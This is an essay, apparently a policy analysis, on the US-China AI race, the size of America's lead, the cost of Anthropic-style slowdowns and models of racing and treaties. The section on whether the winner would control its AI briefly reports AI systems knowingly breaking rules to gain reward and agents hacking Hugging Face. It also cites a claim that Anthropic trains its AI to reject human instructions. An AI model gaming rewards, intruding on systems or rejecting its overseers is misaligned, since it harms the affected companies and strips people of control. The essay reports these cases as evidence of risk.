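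Some people at Chinese laboratories have different ambitions, such as Luo Fuli, who has spoken about self-evolution. Astral Codex Ten names Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as a notable exception to the general Chinese disbelief in superintelligence. A researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues therefore goes too far in claiming that US-associated actors almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, though the story does seem much more popular in Washington than in Beijing.

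The two governments' decisions about chips may be better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are, and neither is acting as if it believes the strongest version of the race argument. Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips, and Washington allowed their sale to China. A government that expected the contest to be over by 2027 would not have made either decision.

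Mateusz warns that an American crash programme might start the race it was meant to win. He cites a journalist's criticism that the commission proposing a new Manhattan Project gave no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Advocates of racing can fairly answer that China's intentions matter less than its abilities, since Beijing could change its mind once Chinese companies can automate AI research.

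### Whether the winner would control what it built

Trump has said that winning the race would itself help address the risks from AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Aschenbrenner gave a fuller version of this idea, arguing that a leader with time to spare could use that time to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government wants to use its lead that way. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

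They also point out that building powerful AI is faster and easier without making it safe. A race therefore rewards whoever takes the most risks, and it leaves less time to learn how to control the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly uses the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to argue that officials who think losing to a rival is unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI.

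The size of that chance is very uncertain. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. More recent evidence comes from the behavior of actual AI systems, which have knowingly broken rules to get a reward. Rendall and colleagues also cite investigations of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These systems were far from superintelligent, which could mean that the problem is still fixable or that it will get much worse.

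Sacks shares some of this fear. Freedom Bunker reports that he has accused Anthropic of training its AI to see itself as a being free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". If he is right, an American victory could mean that a leading American company builds an AI that doesn't obey Americans.

Bauschard finds a related contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China he treats it as a weapon that the state would reliably control. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects could also lose control of their AI, and could threaten democracies if they kept control. Still, it is uncertain whether either country would keep control, so racing is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from a Chinese victory by more than it increases the danger that nobody is in control.

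A small group of officials or executives could control even an obedient superintelligence and use it against their own citizens, so an American victory would not guarantee a victory for democracy.

### Who benefits from the race story

American companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. That year, after a scandal about Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

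AI companies have made the same argument. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, also partly for national security reasons. Both companies would have benefited from relief from state laws regardless of what China was doing.

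Others used the race to win business. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI pushed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, came out less than two months later and warned of the dangers of such a contest.

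This is good evidence that companies repeat the claim because it helps them, but weak evidence that the claim is false. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates sincerely believe it. A company that profits from a warning should expect people to check it, but the company can still be right.

Interested parties also take every side of this debate, and ignoring them all would leave almost no one to listen to. Anthropic and Nvidia have opposite interests in chip sales to China, and both say that their preferred policy will help America win. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal to slow down self-serving too, because it would protect the leading companies from competition. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported groups that shaped Washington's thinking about AGI and chip controls.

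CAISI and UK AISI have run their own tests of Chinese models, so outsiders can judge how close China is without relying on OpenAI's word. But no comparable test shows that a particular regulation would give China the lead. Companies also stand to save the most money from that claim, so it deserves the most suspicion.

### When every lead is a reason to hurry

Advocates of racing have argued for speed whether the US lead seemed small or large. In July 2026, when China seemed to be closing the gap, Sacks used this to argue for minimal regulation, according to Marcus in *An open letter to David Sacks*. Two months later, Trump gave America's lead as his reason not to slow down. Anthropic forecast a lead of 12 to 24 months and called for seizing a "breakaway opportunity", although it later asked for pacing as well. In the fictional scenario of *AI 2027*, a two-month lead is likewise a reason to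 keep going, and a three-month lead is a reason to refuse a pause.

People can consistently argue for speed whether a country is one month ahead or 20 if they think every extra month of lead is equally valuable. But then the size of the lead is irrelevant to their argument. It is useful to ask anyone who cites the lead as a reason for speed how large it would have to be before they would agree to slow down.

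A short lead is a better reason to hurry than a long one, because losing two months would put a country with a one-month lead behind but leave a country with a seven-month lead five months ahead. The measured lead of six to eight months is therefore a reasonable argument against a long delay but a poor one against a short delay.

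## How much slowing down a lead allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the lead, because American companies with a seven-month lead can stay ahead after a two-month delay but not after a two-year one. Within that limit, they can use the time to make their AI safer.

Amodei wants an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He writes that this time could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it to work on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). He thinks the same idea made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. His essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name, and he stresses that pacing does not mean halting training.

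### What nine months would buy

Suppose America is nine months ahead: seven months by public releases, plus the two that ChinaTalk allows for unreleased models. Suppose also that Chinese companies keep their present pace whatever American companies do. If American companies work at a fraction *s* of their usual speed, then:

months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − *s*)

| American speed | Lead falls to three months after | Lead is gone after |
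|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half | 12 months | 18 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 36 months |
| Nine tenths | 60 months | 90 months |

A mild slowdown can last for years, but it doesn't add up to a longer delay than a sharp one. In every row, America gives up nine months of progress by the time its lead is gone. Postponing a dangerous model by a year would mean giving up 12 months, so on these assumptions America couldn't manage even the shorter of the delays Amodei wants. For that, it would need a bigger lead, or China would have to slow down too. Amodei's plan therefore includes export controls and an attempt at global coordination.

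The usual measure of the lead, the lag in months, would not show how fast America was losing it during a slowdown. If American companies stopped completely today, then in three months the best Chinese model would match an American model from nine months earlier, as it does now, although China would need only six more months to catch up. The measured lag would stay at nine months until China drew level. During a slowdown, the gap in capability, measured for example in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is therefore a much better guide than the lag in months.

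### What Anthropic has spent so far

On 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Anthropic has used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

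Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about 12% of a 12-month lead, 15% of a nine-month lead and 23% of a six-month lead.

The American lead probably shrinks by less than that. Smaller research projects at Anthropic have continued, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes, so the company has not lost six full weeks of progress. Other American companies have also kept working. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google or OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic, the American lead can shrink by no more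 than a month, however long Anthropic waits.

Anthropic itself can slow down for much less time. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead. A company that slows down alone loses its place to an American rival long before China catches up. This gives Anthropic a self-interested reason, as well as a public one, to want a law that binds everyone.

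Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because no outsider saw the original schedule. The company had already told investors in its stock-market prospectus in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But if the schedule would have slipped anyway, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks.

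Anthropic says it delayed training partly to protect the new model's weights. If a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead, a six-week delay saves at least as much lead as it uses, on average, if it cuts the chance of theft by roughly 15 percentage points or more. That is a large reduction to expect from six weeks of work, but the calculation leaves out whatever the company learns about alignment in that time.

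### What a compulsory wait would cost

Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the loop of self-improvement from running too fast and give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

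If research stopped during each wait, two waits a year would cost four to six months, and a nine-month lead would last only about two years. But researchers could keep using the previous model. What they lose depends on *g*, how many times faster the new model would make their research compared with the old one:

days lost = days waited × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*)

| Research speed with the new model (*g*) | Two waits of 14 days | Two waits of 60 days | Two waits of 90 days |
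|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 5 days lost | 20 | 30 |
| 1.4 times | 8 | 34 | 51 |
| 2 times | 14 | 60 | 90 |
| 10 times | 25 | 108 | 162 |

The second row is closest to Anthropic's recent experience. METR estimated that the company's pace had about doubled in a year, the same effect as two models that each sped up research 1.4 times. At that rate, the proposed law would cause a delay of between one and two months a year. Companies finish new models more often than twice a year, but this changes the result little because each model is then a smaller improvement.

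The wait would slow a company more as AI took over more of the research. With a model that made research ten times faster, two 90-day waits would set a company back more than five months a year. A 90-day wait would also limit a company to about four generations of self-improvement a year, even if training took no time. This is a sensible speed limit because it slows research only a little while people do most of the work, and much more near the threshold. But a Chinese company without a limit could also gain the most ground near the threshold.

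A company could give up much less by counting more of its work as safety research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Outside evaluators could check, but Zvi doubts that they see enough. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

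The law has a better chance than it did in September. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and could push a bill through, though the White House may resist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more than a wait and have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

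### Whether China would slow down too

All these calculations assume that Chinese companies would keep their pace while American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because so much of their progress depends on American work. It concludes that America could more easily slow down and keep its lead than most people think, perhaps without an agreement with China.

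A Chinese company can catch up with an American one by copying, but to pull ahead it would have to do new research with far fewer chips. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead without copying is 13 or 14 months, or about 15 counting unreleased models. If the 15-month lead is the one that limits a slowdown, American companies could work at half speed for 30 months, instead of 18, before China overtook them. Zvi similarly thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further itself.

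Thirty months is close to the best case. Chinese researchers could use a copied model to start new research from a higher level than they would have reached alone, and might pull ahead soon after catching up. The benefit of withholding American models would also be delayed, because if releases stopped today, Chinese companies would still have about seven months' worth of better American models to learn from. A short slowdown would therefore hardly affect China's pace, and a long one would affect it mainly after most of the lead was gone.

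Events in the autumn of 2026 show how much some Chinese companies depend on America. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but defences against distillation helped delay it, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The new American rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

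Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation soon slows updates to existing models, while a chip shortage mainly slows the pretraining of new ones (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes partly from anonymous sources, and Zhipu has already released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. More importantly, these companies were losing access to American models and chips while American research continued at full speed. If American companies slowed their research but kept selling their models, Chinese companies could still copy them. So although the delays show that America can slow China down, they aren't evidence that an American slowdown would have the same effect.

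### Limiting chips or automated research

Several proposals describe how America might pace its AI development, including ones from the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought. ChinaTalk sorts many of them into limits on what companies may use to build AI and delays before they release it. It expects limits on compute or on automated research to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

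If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, the earlier formula implies that giving up half of all chips would shorten America's lead by about three months, and giving up three quarters would shorten it by about six. These are one-off losses if effective compute in both countries then grows at its usual rate.

Freezing the number of chips would use up far more of the lead. In the earlier example, the 15-fold growth comes from a fivefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in methods. A freeze would leave only the improvement in methods, so progress would fall to about 40% of its normal speed. America would lose about seven months of progress in the first year, and a nine-month lead would be gone after 15 months. A law that took away half the chips but let companies keep buying new ones would reduce the lead much less than a freeze, though it would sound harsher.

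A ban on automated research could also slow American companies substantially. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, each year without it would leave the company six months behind where its current pace would have taken it. METR attributed most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI, so the loss would be somewhat smaller today, but it would grow as AI improved. Chinese companies could meanwhile keep using their own models for research. They would have fewer new American methods to learn from, but an American ban would not make their own AI worse at research.

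### Holding models back from the public

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about making companies wait longer before releasing their models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and would normally release it in March, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it that month. The public lag is seven months, but the real lag is nine. The table shows what might happen if the American company delayed the release by another six months while using the model for research as usual.

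| Situation | American release | Equal Chinese model | Public lag | Real lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | March | October | 7 months | 9 months |
| Held back, and China depends entirely on the release | September | April | 7 months | 15 months |
| Held back, and China depends on it for half its progress | September | January | 4 months | 12 months |
| Held back, and China doesn't depend on it | September | October | 1 month | 9 months |

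In this example, the public lead could fall to one month while the real lead stays the same, or grows if Chinese companies need the released model. Kimi K3 caused alarm in July when it looked a few weeks behind, and a release delay could cause the same alarm. A government planning such a delay would need to explain in advance that the public lead could shrink without any loss of the real one. Otherwise, the apparent loss of the lead could become a reason to end the delay.

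Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months. Amodei has said that the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. He was defending Anthropic's record at the time, and its rivals were free to release their own models, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a delay that applied to everyone.

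American companies would lose money while they waited. ChinaTalk argues that the money wouldn't necessarily go to their Chinese competitors, since a customer who can't buy the newest American model can still buy the previous one. But American companies use their revenue to buy chips, so a long delay would eventually reduce their advantage in compute.

A release delay would give companies more time to test the models they release, but as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it isn't pacing. A company could keep using its best model to build better ones, and if it lost control of that model inside its own data centres, the delay would not have helped. Anthropic's decision to postpone full internal use of one of its models reduces that danger more, but the company also loses research time.

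### If a Chinese company crosses the threshold during the slowdown

A slowdown could go badly wrong if a Chinese company automated its research while American companies were still holding back. Suppose American companies have worked at half speed for a year and have only three months of their lead left. If they stayed at half speed, the Chinese company would catch up in six months at its usual pace. If AI doubled its pace, it would catch up in two months, and if AI made it ten times as fast, it would catch up in about ten days.

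The worst case requires a Chinese company to be close to the threshold, and most would get there only late in the slowdown. If American companies stopped just short of the threshold, a Chinese company that relied on copying would take nearly the whole American lead to get that close. It would probably also speed up less than an American company because it would have fewer chips. The danger is therefore much smaller at the start of a slowdown than at the end, which is a good reason to end the slowdown well before the lead is gone.

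American companies could also speed up again. Freedom Bunker repeats a report from unnamed people that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than any they have sold. A company with a finished model in reserve could resume almost at once if it had kept its chips and staff, but not if it had given up half its chips.

But someone would have to notice that a Chinese company had crossed the threshold, and the company's public releases might not show it until months later. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen the waiting period. Congress could also let the agency shorten it, and could decide beforehand what evidence about China would justify that.

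Waiting periods are also weaker if American companies cannot protect their models. Suppose American law requires a company to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, and a Chinese company steals the model on the day training finishes. The Chinese company could get a three-month head start on building the successor. A delay before training doesn't carry this risk, because there is no new model to steal yet. So Anthropic's decision to improve its security before starting to train is better for the lead than training the model first and leaving it idle.

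### Whether to widen the lead first

If the lead is too short to allow the desired slowdown, the US could try to extend it first. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls on chips and distillation would put America further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. Fist and colleagues at IFP think that all their proposals together could extend the lead to more than two years. That would allow the extra year Amodei wants, with a year left over.

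The slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* reverses this order. OpenBrain uses up its lead first, then rebuilds it with chips from other American companies. This saves time at the start but depends on America being able to regain a lead it has already lost.

Widening the lead first would probably take too long. Since a lead can't grow by more than one month per month, a country with a nine-month lead in December 2026 could not reach 24 months before March 2028. Todd's extrapolation puts AI research close to full automation by the end of 2027. If he is right, America would have to start slowing down before it had finished widening its lead. Widening the lead first is much more practical if the threshold is several years away.

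### Whether any lead will feel large enough

Qian doubts that a bigger lead would persuade people to slow down. She argues that they judge how far ahead America ought to be by how threatening China seems, and that benchmarks do little to change this. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to China's other supposed advantages, which she thinks are exaggerated or matter little at the frontier:

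- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese companies also pay only about an eighth as much.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as America, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and more power can't replace missing chips.
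- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and many Chinese platforms block outsiders from collecting what their users write. Raw data also matters less than it did, because more of the gains now come from later stages of training, which need specialised data.

These replies are convincing for a slowdown of a few months, which is what Qian has in mind, but less so for one that lasts several years. By then China could have many more chips of its own, and cheap electricity would help it run them even if they were inefficient.

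Some evidence supports her wider claim. Yaqiu Wang and Nicholas Bequelin observe in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* that almost every serious proposal to limit American AI companies meets the objection that it would help China. That has been true both when China seemed to be catching up and when Trump said America was ahead.

Some leads may still be enough. Amodei believes a Chinese victory would be disastrous, yet he chose to delay a model when he thought America was only six to 12 months ahead. Zvi also thinks the current lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Wanting a larger lead isn't irrational in itself, because a larger lead allows a longer slowdown. Qian's criticism applies best to people who call the lead "breathing room" but can't name any safety measure they would use a month of it for.

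How America extends its lead also matters. Tighter chip controls could give it more time by slowing China down. Qian notes that some want to widen the gap by speeding up American AI, including through recursive self-improvement. That might add months to the lead, but it would also bring the threshold closer and leave less time to prepare.

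## How the lead affects an agreement with China

A slowdown by American companies uses up their lead only if Chinese companies keep going. If both countries slowed down equally, American companies could take the extra year or two that Amodei wants and still be ahead. An agreement with China would therefore be very valuable to the United States, but China would need its own reasons to sign.

People disagree about whether a big lead makes an agreement more likely. Anthropic thinks America can engage China best from a position of strength, and a country with no hope of winning might plausibly accept limits more readily. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. But a large lead could make every proposed limit look like a plan to keep China behind. Jake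 Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

The Biden administration had already run into this problem. In 2024, a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI. Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In November of that year, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but that didn't require either side to give up any progress in AI.

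### Which limits would keep China behind

China has some reason to be suspicious, because several obvious limits would preserve the American lead. The table shows how three of them would affect a seven-month lead.

| Limit | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Each country stops at its present level | China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts |
| Both countries work at half speed | China needs 14 months, not seven, to reach today's American level |
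| Neither country may go beyond today's best American model | China draws level in about seven months |

Of these options, the common ceiling is the most attractive to China, but the least attractive to anyone in Washington who cares about the lead. America could instead offer chips in return for limits. By the earlier formula, letting China double its compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, so America would be giving up some of its advantage to get an agreement.

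It is unclear how much Beijing would concede in exchange for chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that stopping further export controls was very important for China. Beijing might value a promise of no new restrictions more than permission to buy chips it has mostly turned down.

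### Why knowing who is ahead can add to the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

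A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows how far ahead the leader is, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ:

leader's safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose dropping every precaution would save a team 12 months and the leader is six months ahead, which is a lead of 0.5 on the model's scale. If the leader takes every precaution and enmity is at its maximum, the follower can win by cutting its safety to just under half. That gives it almost an even chance of a safe victory, which it prefers to certain defeat. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety to half. The follower could then win only by dropping all its precautions, which would guarantee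 a disaster, so it has no reason to try.

The result is a 50% chance of disaster. The leader could take every precaution with a 12-month lead, or with a six-month lead if the enmity between the two rivals were half as great. In this model, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

Less intuitively, the teams are safest when they have the least information. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

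| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, maximum enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, half the enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, maximum enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether it is weak or a rival is close behind, so it has less reason to take risks. But the zero chances of disaster depend on the chosen range of capabilities. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, two such teams with maximum enmity would face a 50% chance of disaster.

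This result gives governments little practical reason to avoid measuring the American lead. The teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, and governments could hardly arrange that. Each team in the model also chooses its precautions only once, and it can't watch its rivals, respond to them, copy their work or sign agreements with them. Armstrong and his co-authors mention coordination as a way out of the race, but they don't model it.

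### When a lead helps and when it hurts

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, gives two states a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, a figure based on surveys of experts. Each state's best choice depends on four things:

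- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the loser gets nothing
- the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1
- doubt about the prize, meaning how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence and who would do it first

Four situations can result. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each state pauses if it is sure that the other will, and otherwise races. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

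Suppose the leader pauses. The laggard will pause too only if it considers losing control costly enough:

cost of losing control ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × *P* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, σ is the uncertainty about the prize, and *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both pause. A bigger gap raises *P*, so the laggard needs a greater fear of disaster before it will stop. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the fear required is 1.6 when the two sides are even and 3.6 when the gap is 0.2. A laggard that far behind gives up little by racing, because it would probably lose anyway. Its chance of winning is 12% if both pause, but 38% if it races while the leader pauses.

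The gap is not measured in units of time. Racing instead of pausing is worth 0.15 on the same scale, so a laggard that races while the leader pauses cannot quite close a gap of 0.2. The next table gives the outcome for different gaps and costs, with *W* and σ unchanged.

| Cost of losing control | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
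| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A lead can therefore either prevent an agreement or make one easier, depending on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is. If losing control is only twice as bad as winning is good, two equal rivals could agree to pause, but a lead ruins the agreement. If it is five times as bad, equal rivals still need to trust each other, but a leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best choice is then to pause too. A government that wants to use its lead to get an agreement should first work out how much the other government fears losing control.

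The room for an agreement also depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the required cost at a gap of 0.2 would fall from 3.6 to 2.2. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, points out that when Trump says "Whoever wins AI, wins", he assumes the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

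Sinha also applies the model to Amodei, whose first essay he calls "a Subversion document". In it, Amodei assumes that China will not stop and proposes export controls to keep it from overtaking a slower America. Sinha argues that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The formula mostly supports him, since tighter controls would widen the gap and make China less willing to pause. But they would also reduce the danger to the leader if China kept racing. At a gap of 0.5, a racing laggard would have only a 3% chance of beating a leader that had paused.

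Roussel and his colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. They cite open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, although in their model the outcome often depends on how much the laggard fears losing control.

The preprint has not been through peer review, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model's formulas, one of the two states always wins, so more uncertainty brings the odds closer to even but never allows for the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence. The model also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad, and that each chooses only once, without being able to check what the other has done. The researchers acknowledge several of these limits and suggest a version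 in which states can respond to each other over time.

### When rivals can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race in which two rivals can change speed at any time. They had companies in mind but think their results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of that research. Both sides race if the risk is low and slow down voluntarily if it is high. In between, they could do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

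Suppose that all-out development by both sides raises each side's income by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast. Both sides are then better off slowing to the pace of safety research if racing would carry a disaster risk above 5% a year. They might still race when the risk is somewhat above 5%, because neither wants to slow down alone.

In this model, a joint slowdown means that the leader waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up, while the follower continues at full speed. The follower's progress adds no danger because risk in the model depends only on the best AI in the world. This arrangement resembles the common ceiling, which Beijing has the most reason to accept. Washington would have to accept losing its lead.

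Secrecy makes such restraint harder to sustain. If a company can use a model for months before its rival finds out, it can build a bigger lead before the rival responds, so cheating is more tempting. Armstrong and his co-authors found that ignorance made a race safer, but the teams in their race choose only once. Information can lead those teams to gamble, but it can't help them catch a cheat, which an agreement depends on. Holding American models back from release for longer might protect the American lead, but it would also give China less reason to believe that America was keeping its word.

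### When the two sides disagree about the lead

Two governments can also fail to agree because each expects to do well without a deal. Suppose America expects its lead to grow to 12 months, while China expects to cut it to three. Each would give up some ground to reduce the danger of a disaster, so an agreement is possible only if:

months America would give up + months China would give up ≥ lead America expects − lead China expects

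In this example, the two sides must be willing to give up a total of nine months to reach a deal. If both expected a lead of seven months, or both expected 20, any shared fear of disaster would be enough for a deal. On this simple account, the size of the lead affects the terms, while disagreement about it can prevent a deal. The calculation treats every month as equally valuable, which may be wrong if China thinks it could never recover from falling a year behind.

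The two sides can easily disagree about how large the lead is. China Daily's gap of 3% and the American estimates of six to eight months could both describe roughly the same gap, so each government can choose the figure that suits it. Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting" compared with planes or missiles, and expect countries to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Tests that both governments accepted would help them negotiate, even if China learned from them that it was further behind than it had thought.

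### What an inspector could count

Cold War treaties mostly limited things a rival could see. Sinha gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped missile numbers. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

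Chips and electricity are easier to measure than research, because few factories can make advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. The count would still be imperfect, since Chinese companies have smuggled chips and rented many others abroad.

Even if inspectors counted every chip correctly, they would miss the progress that matters most near the threshold, which comes from better methods. An agreement that froze both countries' chips would cut progress to about 40% of its usual speed, as in the earlier example. But if automated research then made methods improve four times as fast, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast as before the freeze, even though neither country had added chips.

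Inspectors inside the laboratories would see more, but perhaps not enough to check compliance. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only estimate the company's speed-up at between 1.5 and 2.8 times. If a treaty had capped the speed-up at two times, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would be easier to check, because the company's records should show whether it used the model during the wait, though inspectors would need to know that the records were complete.

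Inspection could also give away the lead. A foreign inspector who learned why a laboratory was progressing so fast would probably find something worth copying, and the country that is ahead has more to lose from this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, even though METR is an American organisation that the company had invited in. Sinha doubts that even this arrangement is independent enough, noting that bank examiners work for the regulator rather than the bank. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might one day help monitor arms control agreements, though each country would then need to trust the AI.

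How much cheating matters depends on how long it goes unnoticed:

months of progress gained = months undetected × (cheater's speed − permitted speed)

If both countries agreed to work at half speed and China secretly kept its usual pace, it would need 14 months to erase a seven-month American lead, and America could probably notice the violation in time. If automated research let China work at ten times its usual pace, it would need only about 22 days.

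China would have no such protection if the United States cheated, because it would start seven months behind and fall further behind every month. A lead therefore makes an agreement less risky for the United States to sign and riskier for China, unless inspectors can detect cheating quickly. The lead also offers almost no protection once AI can greatly speed up research, so a treaty that relies on it has to come before then.

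### What the two governments have agreed so far

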